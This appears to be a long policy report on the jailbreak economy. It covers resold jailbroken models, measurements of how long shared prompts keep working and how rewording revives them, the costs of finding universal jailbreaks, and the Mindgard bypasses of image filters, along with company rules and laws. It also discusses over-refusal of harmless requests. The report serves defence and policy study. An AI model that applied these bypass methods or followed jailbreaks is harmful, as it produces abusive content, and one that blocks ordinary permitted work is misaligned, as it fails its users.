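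In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports jailbreak activity on forums, GitHub, Telegram and in direct messages between July 2025 and July 2026. Stevens concedes that much of the early material was unverified and often didn't work. More recently, according to Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks*, users have begun turning jailbreaks into repeatable procedures that include testing and retrying. If so, some of the checking that forum readers used to do in the comments now happens before anyone shares the technique.

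New models attract attention quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by the next day someone had posted about it on a dark-web forum, according to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026). The firm also saw people offering jailbreaks for other Claude models on Telegram. It calls these jailbreaks "alleged" and says it can't always verify its information independently, so the offers are better evidence of demand than of working techniques.

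*Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, July 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a hacker who turned a jailbreak of Claude into a commercial service for attacks. Members of a criminal community had started testing the method and passing it on, so even a paid technique went through the same stages as hobbyists' techniques had in 2023.

Some of these services operate almost openly. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports ThreatDown's finding that a subscription chatbot aimed at cybercriminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Google indexed the site, which had a public price list with five tiers. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that another seller used a hacking forum to offer an uncensored model as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. Sophos, the security firm that found the offer,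 warns in *Devil’s advocate?* that such services lower the technical barrier to cybercrime.

In 2026, experts from the security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg studied the leaked source code of one such product. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) summarised their findings. Sellers charged $60 to $700 for access to general-purpose models advertised as unrestricted AI for hacking. The leaked service ran an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with hidden instructions to act like an AI without limits. It answered from public articles on cybersecurity. The seller had made up the advertised scanning tools and the generator of viruses that change their own code.

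More than 4,000 people had registered for the service and about 200 had paid. A security firm would gain more from a frightening discovery, which makes this finding more credible, though it covers only one service. It also matches 2023 work by Lin and colleagues, cited by Hughes and colleagues, that found only eight underlying systems behind 212 jailbreak services.

xAI could cut off every customer of a service that resells Grok at once, but a seller with a downloaded Mistral model keeps a working copy even after losing the sales page or the Telegram channel.

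## How long does a shared technique keep working, and what can AI companies do?

A shared technique works until the AI company patches it, which can take days or most of a year. The best early measurements come from JailbreakHub, which gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from forums and websites. Shen and colleagues tested some of these prompts to see how often they worked and whether model updates stopped them.

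### Testing the prompts of 2023

The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's policy then forbade, from fraud and malicious software to legal advice and political lobbying. They picked five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters of similar jailbreaks and asked every question five times with each prompt, which makes 107,250 question samples. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and three open-weight models (ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna).

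Researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when someone uses a given technique. A general description of the subject did not count as an answer. The 55 prompts averaged 68.5% on GPT-3.5. Five prompts scored above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days.

The prompt had circulated for 240 days, but that doesn't show it worked the whole time, because the main tests used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two later versions.

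| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Small clusters, average | Small clusters, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The June version was barely more resistant than the March one, while the November version stopped most of the prompts. These results don't establish an exact lifetime, because they cover only three versions and some of the prompts first appeared after March. But a good technique in 2023 could evidently last for months.

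GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, including 97% of those on political lobbying but only 5% of those on illegal activity and fewer than 1% of those on fraud. An overall score of 0.95 therefore includes many questions that needed no jailbreak. The best prompts also reached 100% on illegal activity and fraud, so their high scores don't come only from easy questions.

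Many shared prompts were much less useful. On PaLM 2, the average jailbreak raised the success rate only from 0.528 to 0.555. Some prompts made a model less likely to comply because they gave it a role so narrow that it refused anything outside it. In a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, about 61% had a success rate of 0.8 or lower on GPT-3.5.

A jailbroken model can also answer badly. Prompts in one cluster told the model to swear in every sentence, and its advice to a person with unexplained joint pain was to take painkillers and put up with it. The success rate measures whether the model answered, so a wrong answer can count as a success. Hughes and colleagues found complaints on criminal forums about bad answers from jailbroken products.

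### Resistance in 2025 and 2026

Models have since become much harder to jailbreak on a few subjects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests by the government body's expert staff. They found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tried. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier.

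Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the Institute, put that improvement at from roughly ten minutes to seven hours. Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

More capable models weren't much more resistant to jailbreaks, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed the large gains in resistance to companies' targeted spending on separate classifiers and extra training. If that's right, models will stay easy to jailbreak on subjects where companies spend little, even as the models become more capable.

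These times measure how long experts took to discover a technique. Someone who copies the finished technique from a forum needs only a minute, so a defense that takes seven hours to break protects the model only until the person who broke it shares the technique.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead measures discovery in money, using a July 2026 test of four leading models. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and calculated what an attacker would spend to find a combination that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The test covered 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives and cyberattacks, according to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

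| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one covering every subject; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The host of The Cognitive Revolution said that Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had until recently been "fairly bearish" about defences against this kind of misuse. The results for the two strongest models are a good reason to be less pessimistic. But the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of one way of searching, and the researchers held some attacks back. Skilled people found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search did against some models.

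Both tests concentrate on the subjects that companies guard most closely. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT on an everyday subject, using accounts set up for teenagers, including a supposed 13-year-old. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reported in December that the share of harmful responses rose to 82% once the researchers disguised their risky requests. Fasting advice is guarded less closely than biology, presumably because it can't kill thousands of people, but far more users are likely to ask for it.

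Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that attackers' success rate had been falling but remained relatively high. They also complained that companies differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. FAR.AI found that AI companies usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which shows improvement but doesn't allow comparisons between companies. A single figure for "current resistance" wouldn't mean much anyway, because the same model can resist attacks for hours on one subject and minutes on another.

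### From discovery to patch

An AI company has to find a technique before it can patch it. Its staff can watch public forums, as Anthropic's do, or search the company's records for answers the filter should have stopped. It can also pay people to report weaknesses, through a bounty programme or a contest. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowdsourced effort that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

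Bounties give the company private notice of a technique, which forum posts don't. They appeal less to people who want an audience or who, like Pliny, want the data made public. They also don't help with techniques already on Reddit.

Once a company has examples of a technique, it can train the model to resist them, which is called adversarial training, or retrain its classifiers without changing the main model. Nearly every leading company uses adversarial training, according to Bengio and colleagues, but developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers usually act first.

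Banning a persistent user can stop them from trying variant after variant of a technique, at least until they open another account, but it doesn't stop the technique from working for others. Bengio and colleagues warn that bans can hinder useful safety research, since a researcher testing a filter may look just like an abuser. They also warn that some kinds of misuse are hard to detect.

*Rapid Response* (2024) proposes a test of a defence in which the company waits for new jailbreaks, then patches its system to block similar ones after seeing a few examples. The test measures how far the patch cuts the success rate of the attacks it was meant for and of variants the company hasn't seen, and how many harmless requests the patched system refuses. It assumes that the company can recognise a jailbroken answer, but only after it has reached the user.

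OpenAI's November 2023 update made shared prompts much less effective in the form people had posted them, although OpenAI never announced it as a patch. Shen and colleagues found that the average success rate of these prompts fell from 0.685 to 0.103, and that about 71% of them dropped below 0.1.

The blocked prompts worked much better after the researchers used software to reword them. The average success rate recovered to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the rewording method, and the best prompt's rate rose from 0.477 to as high as 0.857. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original's score, which is a few minutes' work for a person.

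The updated model refused even harmless arithmetic questions when they came with one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. If the safeguard responded mainly to the jailbreak's wording rather than the question, that would also explain why rewording the jailbreaks worked so well. The test provides little evidence about the effect on ordinary users, who don't add jailbreaks to arithmetic questions.

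Adding a separate filter helped less than the update had. Shen and colleagues tested three filters on the March version. OpenAI's own moderation tool cut the average success rate by 0.091, and the other two cut it by 0.030 and 0.019. OpenAI's tool cut the most successful prompt's rate by 0.431, so it helped more against the worst case than on average. All three filters are several years old, and the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show what companies can do when they invest much more.

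### The Mindgard case

In 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, slightly altered a prompt that people were sharing widely to get funny pictures from ChatGPT. The new version produced gory and sexualised images, though it contained no request for either, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished in June. One image showed a young woman tied up and gagged in a bare room.

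Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC approached OpenAI, the company said it had investigated the trend and "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers made further small changes, and the prompt still produced disturbing images.

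Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from alarming discoveries. But the BBC saw some of the images, and OpenAI effectively admitted in its response that something needed fixing. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many other people had found the same variant, or whether the new safeguards stopped most of them. A patch that professional testers can get around may still stop people who paste in an old prompt and give up when it fails.

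OpenAI had faced a similar problem a few months earlier. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to make sexualised images of invented and real people. Mindgard found it on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. OpenAI told the BBC it had blocked an earlier method, which made nude images of real people by swapping in their faces. Mindgard then showed the BBC a new image it had made another way.

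In July, Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had used the technique from the June case on a rival's model, Grok, with a video showing it working. When Axios's journalists tried the prompt, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a few failed attempts don't prove that a technique has stopped working.

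### The cost in refused requests

An AI company could stop many more jailbreaks if it didn't care how many harmless requests it refused. Fable 5's original biology classifier was close to that extreme, and Anthropic needed about two months to narrow it. A company that rushes out a patch has less time to check which harmless requests it also blocks.

Gemini users have complained about the same problem, but the evidence is patchy. Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?* (2026) described a flood of complaints on Reddit and X in early August, mostly about lost context, endless loops and basic errors. Some users also thought Google had sharply tightened its safety systems and usage limits, causing answers to stop mid-sentence or come from a smaller model. The article doesn't establish that Google changed its filter, since Google hadn't responded when it appeared and a strained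 server could produce some of the same symptoms.

Individual posts on Google's own forum are more specific. In *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, a user says a request to add a green tint to an ordinary video was rejected as harmful. The user links this to an earlier bug, so Google may not have intended the rejection. In *Full responses now get erased instead of stopping generation*, another user complains that filters block normal creative work and treat writers who use heavy themes as "problematic". Neither post can show how common such refusals are.

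Over-refusal may also create more jailbreakers. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, most people who had been refused tried again. Someone whose request for a green tint was rejected has a good reason to look for a workaround, and will find one on the same forum as everyone else. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

### Patch or takedown: an invented example

This example uses invented numbers to compare a patch by the AI company with a takedown by the host platform. Suppose people try a technique 200 times a day, 40% of tries succeed, and interest lasts 30 days. If nobody acts, the technique succeeds 200 × 0.4 × 30 = 2,400 times.

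If the AI company completely blocks the technique with a patch at the end of day 3, the total is the 240 successes from the first three days. If the host platform instead removes the post then, without a patch, and this halves the number of later tries, the total is 240 for the first three days plus 100 × 0.4 × 27 = 1,080 for the rest, or 1,320.

The patch looks far better, but the comparison assumes that the patch works perfectly and the takedown is half effective. The next table changes some of the assumptions.

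| What happens | Successes in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 2,400 |
| Perfect patch after day 3 | 240 |
| Takedown after day 3 halves later tries | 1,320 |
| Patch after day 3, but variants succeed 10% of the time | 780 |
| Patch after day 3, but variants succeed 25% of the time | 1,590 |
| Perfect patch after day 15 | 1,200 |
| Takedown after day 3, then perfect patch after day 15 | 720 |

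A takedown that halves the number of tries has the same effect as a patch that halves the success rate, which in this example means lowering it to 20%. OpenAI's November 2023 update cut the average success rate of copied prompts by 85%. It cut the success rate of reworded versions by only 43% to 61%, which is about as effective as the takedown. So the advantage of a patch over a takedown depends heavily on whether users copy old prompts or keep rewriting them.

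Each day without any action adds 80 successes, so removing the post quickly can help while the AI company works on a patch. Once the company has a perfect patch, removing the post does nothing more for that model, though it may protect other models on which the technique still works.

The example also assumes a steady 200 tries a day, but a popular post probably gets most of its attention early. If half of the 6,000 tries came in the first three days, there would be 1,200 successes before anyone acted. The final total would be 1,200 with a perfect patch and 1,800 with the takedown, so acting on day 3 would prevent far fewer successes in either case.

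If a technique works 40% of the time, someone who tries it five times has a 92% chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent. If a patch lowers the success rate to 10%, the chance over five tries falls to 41%, but someone who tries 20 times still has an 88% chance. Patches are therefore better at stopping casual users than determined ones, unless the company notices the repeated attempts and bans the account.

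The weakest assumption is the halving, because a takedown could remove the only copy of a post or send its readers to a dozen others. The totals also count a gory chapter for a novel and a fake nude of a classmate as one success each, so they can't show which response prevents more harm.

### Do open forums help defenders?

Many jailbreakers argue that posting techniques in public makes models safer. The strongest support for this is that companies need real examples to train their defences, and forums supply many for free. Shen and colleagues, who have no stake in jailbreaking, recommend collecting and testing shared prompts regularly, because rare but effective ones are easy to miss. In their sample, three obscure prompts still had success rates above 0.8 after the November update.

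Publicity can also get a company to act when a private report has not. Experiences like Mindgard's lead researchers to publish, although the order of events in that case doesn't prove that the BBC's call prompted OpenAI to act.

Some evidence suggests that defenders learn from attacks they can see. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) examines players who defend AI systems against each other's prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input to override its owner's orders. Players who changed their defences after a breach did so after a median of 2.9 hours, and later attacks of the same family succeeded less often against them. When players changed nothing, such attacks succeeded 55% of the time. Some players also reused the attack that had beaten them against others. Players don't have millions of ordinary customers to worry about, so their speed doesn't show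 how quickly a company could respond. But people on both sides of the argument would expect defenders to use what they see both to improve their defences and to attack others.

The argument against open forums starts from the same fact, that a post reaches abusers as soon as it reaches the company. An abuser only has to copy the post, while the company has to find it, reproduce the problem, build a patch and check what else the patch blocks. Until the company releases the patch, nearly all the benefit goes to people who want the blocked output.

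A technique posted for one company's model may also work on others. The best prompts in JailbreakHub, mostly written for ChatGPT, had success rates of 0.91 to 0.97 on PaLM 2, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. Mindgard's technique worked on both ChatGPT and Grok. When one company patches its model, the others remain vulnerable, and some of those companies may not be paying attention to such posts.

FAR.AI's results particularly challenge the view that companies fix weaknesses once they become public. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in July 2026 used components from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about 15 minutes with a search engine. Every weakness the researchers found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. Other companies had already acted on the public information, but its availability hadn't made the makers of the weaker models spend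 the money to fix the weaknesses.

As a compromise, a researcher can report a technique to the AI company privately and publish it after a deadline, whether or not the company has acted. This gives the company a head start. Mindgard did this with its earlier discovery, publishing 22 days after its report. The approach suits professionals who have a contact at the company and a reputation to protect, but a hobbyist who wants to share a funny result is unlikely to wait three weeks.

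Much of the disagreement depends on what a company can learn without the forum. If it can detect jailbroken answers in its own records, as the *Rapid Response* design assumes, it will see a technique as soon as people use it, even one shared only in a private Discord group, and public posts would add little. If its detection is poor, its staff may first hear of a problem from a forum, and removing the post before they see it would do some harm. The host platform could avoid that by sending the company a copy before taking the post down. The maker of an open-weight model has no records to search and cannot patch copies people have already downloaded, so a public post can help it only with the next model.

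## What do platform rules and laws forbid?

AI companies forbid people to jailbreak their models, but most host platforms have no rule that mentions jailbreaks. Recent laws mainly cover AI-generated images and the apps people build to make them. Posting a jailbreak technique often breaks no law, so a moderator who wants to remove the post usually has to find a platform rule that covers it.

### The AI companies' rules

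OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI, which now sets the rules for Grok, all ban both jailbreaking and the harmful outputs people use it to get. Users must accept these rules to use the services, so jailbreaking breaches a contract even if it breaks no law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August. Google covers the subject in both its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and its general terms of service, which ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Conduct and Acceptable Use* quotes as they stood in July 2026.

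| Company | Words that ban the technique | Exception for testing or research | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "circumventing our safeguards"; "unsolicited safety testing" | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | Loss of access or "other penalties", with an appeal |
| Anthropic | "Intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" | Anthropic's prior authorization | A warning, limits on use, suspension or termination |
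| Google | "Circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters" | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work | A notice, then restrictions on the product or the account for repeat violations |
| SpaceXSI | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | Membership of an official red team, or written consent | Action against the account, up to termination |

OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" covers more than jailbreaks. In early 2023, a spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models. Someone who does that today without an invitation breaks the written policy, even if they report everything they find. OpenAI may well choose not to punish a helpful tester, but the tester can't know that beforehand.

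Google's general terms prohibit jailbreaking "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs". Its AI policy is less strict. When Google revised that policy, it said it had added room for exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses, but it promises only that it "may" make them. An academic who tests Gemini outside Google's testing programmes would therefore be relying on the company's goodwill.

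Professionals in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through two Anthropic verification programmes, one for each field. These programmes help a biologist whose legitimate questions keep triggering the filter, but they don't clearly permit anyone to attack the filter itself. Anthropic also says that a blocked request is not in itself a violation, so the student whose question about snake venom went to a weaker model did nothing wrong.

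Two of these companies also protect their competitors' filters. Anthropic prohibits using its products to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", and Google's ban covers content that helps people get past the safety filters on "others' or Google's services". A user who asks Claude to write a jailbreak for ChatGPT therefore breaks Anthropic's rules before trying it on ChatGPT. All these policies apply only to people using the company's own products, so they don't cover someone who copies a jailbreak from one forum to another without opening a chatbot.

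Penalties usually affect only the user's account. According to the enforcement page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, software and human reviewers look for attempts to get around safety protections, and users who repeatedly violate the policy may lose access to their whole Google account. That could hurt more than losing a chatbot, since the same account may hold years of email. But OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all report child sexual abuse material to outside authorities.

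### The host platforms' rules

Reddit's closest rule to a ban on sharing jailbreaks is Rule 8, which prohibits breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. This wording appears in an archived copy of the rules on the US Supreme Court's website, and it stayed the same when Reddit (2025) later renamed the rules. Reddit cited Rule 8 when it closed a large jailbreaking community in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025), although a post about ChatGPT doesn't obviously interfere with Reddit.

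Intent matters more on YouTube. Google's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* prohibits hacking demonstrations meant to steal passwords, expose personal data or seriously harm others. The rule probably covers a video about getting password-stealing software out of a chatbot, but not one about getting gory fiction.

An earlier version of Discord's *Community Guidelines* prohibited activities that could compromise the security of an account, network or system. That rule applies more clearly to stealing a password than to writing a prompt that gets around a safety filter, though a moderator could argue that the filter is part of a system's security. Telegram's much shorter terms deal mainly with scams, illegal trade and, on public channels, violence and illegal pornography. Hugging Face's rules focus on harmful content and models, including sexual content made without the consent of the people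 in it.

X and GitHub have the most specific rules. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes the clause on jailbreaking that X added in 2026, and GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* have special rules for code that both attackers and defenders can use. The table quotes Discord's earlier guidelines and describes Telegram's and Hugging Face's terms as of 2025.

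| Host platform | Does it ban the technique? | Does it ban harmful outputs? | Exception for research | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Not by name; Rule 8 bans anything that "interferes with normal use of Reddit" | Yes, if illegal | None in Rule 8 | From a warning to a permanent ban |
| X | Yes, for bypassing X's controls, "including through 'jailbreaking'" | Yes, if illegal; users answer for their prompts and outputs | None in the clause as quoted | Suspension or termination |
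| Discord | Not by name; bans acts that "compromise the security of an account, network, or system" | Yes, including non-consensual intimate imagery | None in that clause | From a warning to a permanent ban |
| Telegram | Not by name | Some kinds, mainly on public channels | None specific to AI | Removal or a ban |
| YouTube | Only with intent to "steal credentials, compromise personal data or cause serious harm" | Yes, under several policies | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context | A warning, then strikes that can end a channel |
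| GitHub | Only if it "directly supports unlawful active attack or malware campaigns" | Yes, including obscene and unlawful content | Dual-use code; authorized bug bounties | Removal, suspension or termination, with an appeal |
| Hugging Face | Not by name | Yes, including sexual content made without consent | None specific to jailbreaks | Removal or restricted access |

### Does X's ban cover jailbreaks of other companies' models?

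Since 15 January 2026, X's terms have prohibited attempts to bypass the platform's controls through "jailbreaking" and "prompt engineering or injection". The previous terms, from November 2024, had no such clause. Prompt engineering usually means wording a request well, so the ban makes sense only if it depends on the user's intent.

X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) mentions "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" but not jailbreaking. Pliny the Liberator spotted the word "jailbreaking" in the full text, according to PiunikaWeb. X revised its terms again on 9 October. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) doesn't mention jailbreaking, but users can infer little from this about whether the wording changed, because the earlier summary left it out too.

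The clause most naturally covers Grok and other features on X. *You are prohibited from attempting to gain unauthorized access* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), an entry on a volunteer site that annotates terms of service, quotes the start of X's list of forbidden acts. The list applies to what people do "while accessing or using the Services". A person who posts a ChatGPT jailbreak on X is using X to publish text, but the filter they got past belongs to OpenAI and runs somewhere else.

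A broader item in the same list forbids users to "probe, scan, or test the vulnerability of any system or network", which could include ChatGPT. But the rule applies only to tests done while using X. Someone who tested ChatGPT on OpenAI's own site and described the result on X the next day doesn't fit that description well.

Posts about jailbreaking Grok are harder to classify. The writer may have broken the clause by testing the technique on X, and any reader who tries it there will break it too. But explaining how to bypass a control is different from bypassing it. The penalties for mass data collection in X's terms cover a user who "induces or knowingly facilitates" a violation, but CryptoSlate's comparison of the old and new terms shows no similar words in the jailbreaking clause. This suggests that the clause doesn't cover explanations, though X might disagree.

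X's opinion will usually decide the matter, because users have few good ways to challenge a ban. The October terms let X suspend accounts for reasons as broad as "risk of legal exposure", according to ConductAtlas. Users outside Europe would have to sue in Texas and without a class action. The January terms capped X's liability in most disputes at $100. Users in the European Union and the UK can also challenge some decisions through complaint procedures that their own laws require.

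### How GitHub treats dual-use code

Security researchers publish working attack code so that others can check whether their systems are vulnerable, but criminals can download it too. GitHub, which hosts much of this code, judges it by how people use it. It bans material that directly supports an unlawful attack in progress, such as a malicious program that victims download from GitHub's own servers. Even then, the ban applies only if the material had "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose" before the abuse began. Researchers can therefore normally leave up code that demonstrates a flaw, even after a criminal has copied it.

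A collection of jailbreak prompts should pass this test fairly easily. The text doesn't attack anything while it is hosted on GitHub, and defenders can clearly use it, as the JailbreakHub dataset illustrates. GitHub's ban on "using GitHub as a platform for propagating abuse on other platforms" seems more applicable, but it appears in a list about spam and fake accounts. PiunikaWeb reported in December 2025 that GitHub was removing repositories, but it didn't name any of them or the rule that GitHub had applied.

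In 2024 GitHub proposed a stricter rule for tools that make non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation, and invited comments for 30 days. Several people objected in the public discussion of GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. One pointed out that people commonly make sexual deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image model. The rule would do little if GitHub exempted such models, but it would remove a lot of legitimate software if GitHub didn't.

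GitHub's staff chose the exemption. They would allow general-purpose tools and remove those "created specifically for" making such imagery, judging each project by its context and by how its makers described its use. They also said that code for uncensoring a model, which removes its trained refusals, would generally be acceptable for research. Another commenter had already pointed out a weakness in this approach, which is that the maker of an abusive tool can describe it as something else.

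The developer of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, said GitHub was about to remove the project. They said they would give their next face-swapping method only to VIP customers, and that people who build deepfake detectors would lose material to train on. GitHub's staff replied that they wanted to keep such work public and were asking for changes, including no links to sites that promote non-consensual intimate imagery. The developer answered that GitHub might still remove the project a year later under a new policy. They may have threatened to withhold the new method out of anger, but the problem is real, because GitHub can't see what developers decide not to publish there.

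### Laws on outputs

The main US law on synthetic sexual images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It bans knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent and makes doing so a crime. The ban includes any "digital forgery", a synthetic image that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

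The removal duty began a year later, on 19 May 2026. Sites and apps that mainly carry users' posts must let victims request removal and must take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply.

Suppose someone posts a prompt on Reddit that makes a chatbot undress people in photographs, and adds a realistic fake nude of a colleague to show that it works. If the colleague sends Reddit a request, the law gives Reddit two days to remove the picture but doesn't require it to remove the prompt. If a reader then uses the prompt to undress someone else, the new victim has to find the new picture and send another request.

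UK law goes further by also covering steps before an image is shared. Sharing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent has been a crime there since January 2024, and since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one of an adult or ask someone else to. In the kind of group that Molas and Lopes observed, one member requests an image and another makes it. Both may have committed an offence under UK law, even if nobody ever posts the result in public.

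EU countries have until June 2027 to put a directive on violence against women into national law. The directive requires them to punish people who publish manipulated sexual images without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. For now, a victim's legal protection depends on the country.

National laws also affect what a global platform removes. According to X's summary of its January terms, the company may have to remove content that is harmful under EU or UK law, even if the content is legal, but will do so only where that law applies.

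### Laws on tools

The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. These apps turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act that entered into force in July, introduced the ban. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

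An app advertised for digitally undressing women is easy for regulators to judge. A general-purpose chatbot that does this only after a jailbreak is much harder, because its maker tried to prevent it. If regulators blamed the maker for every successful jailbreak, no company could safely offer an image model in Europe, but if they never did, a company could install a superficial filter and blame its users. The quality of the filter will therefore probably matter a great deal, which would give AI companies a legal reason to patch jailbreaks quickly.

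Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. A regulator can fine a company that sells an app, but not an anonymous person who runs a modified model at home. Instead, criminal law governs how that person uses the images the model generates.

The UK government promised in December 2025 to outlaw nudification tools. In January 2026, after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, it said it would do so through its Crime and Policing Bill. When introduced in February 2025, the bill already proposed a maximum sentence of five years for making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child sexual abuse material.

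The same bill comes unusually close to punishing people for sharing a technique. The UK already had a law against possessing manuals on how to abuse children, and the bill extended it to guidance on using AI to make abuse images. A person could therefore commit a crime by keeping written instructions, even without using a model.

### When sharing a method leads to court

Microsoft brought the best-known case in December 2024, in a federal court in Virginia, against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that members of the group collected customers' login credentials exposed on public websites, used them to get into its AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with detailed instructions for making harmful images. It also alleged that buyers made thousands of such images, including sexual images of celebrities.

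The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in several countries.

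The seizure seems to have shaken the group. Microsoft said members began to speculate about who the defendants were, and some wrote to its lawyers to blame each other. But courts grant orders like these before trial, so they don't establish that every part of the alleged conduct was illegal. The case also rests heavily on stolen credentials and paid access, so it offers little guidance on the legal position of a hobbyist who uses their own account and posts a prompt for free.

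China has prosecuted people who ran an AI service for customers. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The court relied partly on the hidden instructions they had written to get the underlying model past its restrictions on sexual content. The developers appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai began hearing the case in January 2026.

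In effect, the court treated the jailbreak as evidence that the developers had produced the chats themselves, although users had typed half of every conversation. Neither developer went to prison for publishing a jailbreak technique. China bans pornography in general, whereas much of what the app produced would have been legal in the United States or Europe.

### Free speech and the immunity of platforms

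The First Amendment would limit any US law against posting jailbreaks. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that the government can't punish someone for advocating crime unless they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A forum post that a stranger might misuse next month is far from meeting that standard.

The First Amendment gives instructions less protection when the writer means to help a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help murderers. Few people who post jailbreaks would admit such an intent, and most don't know who will read the post. A seller who advertises a jailbroken model to fraudsters has a weaker defense.

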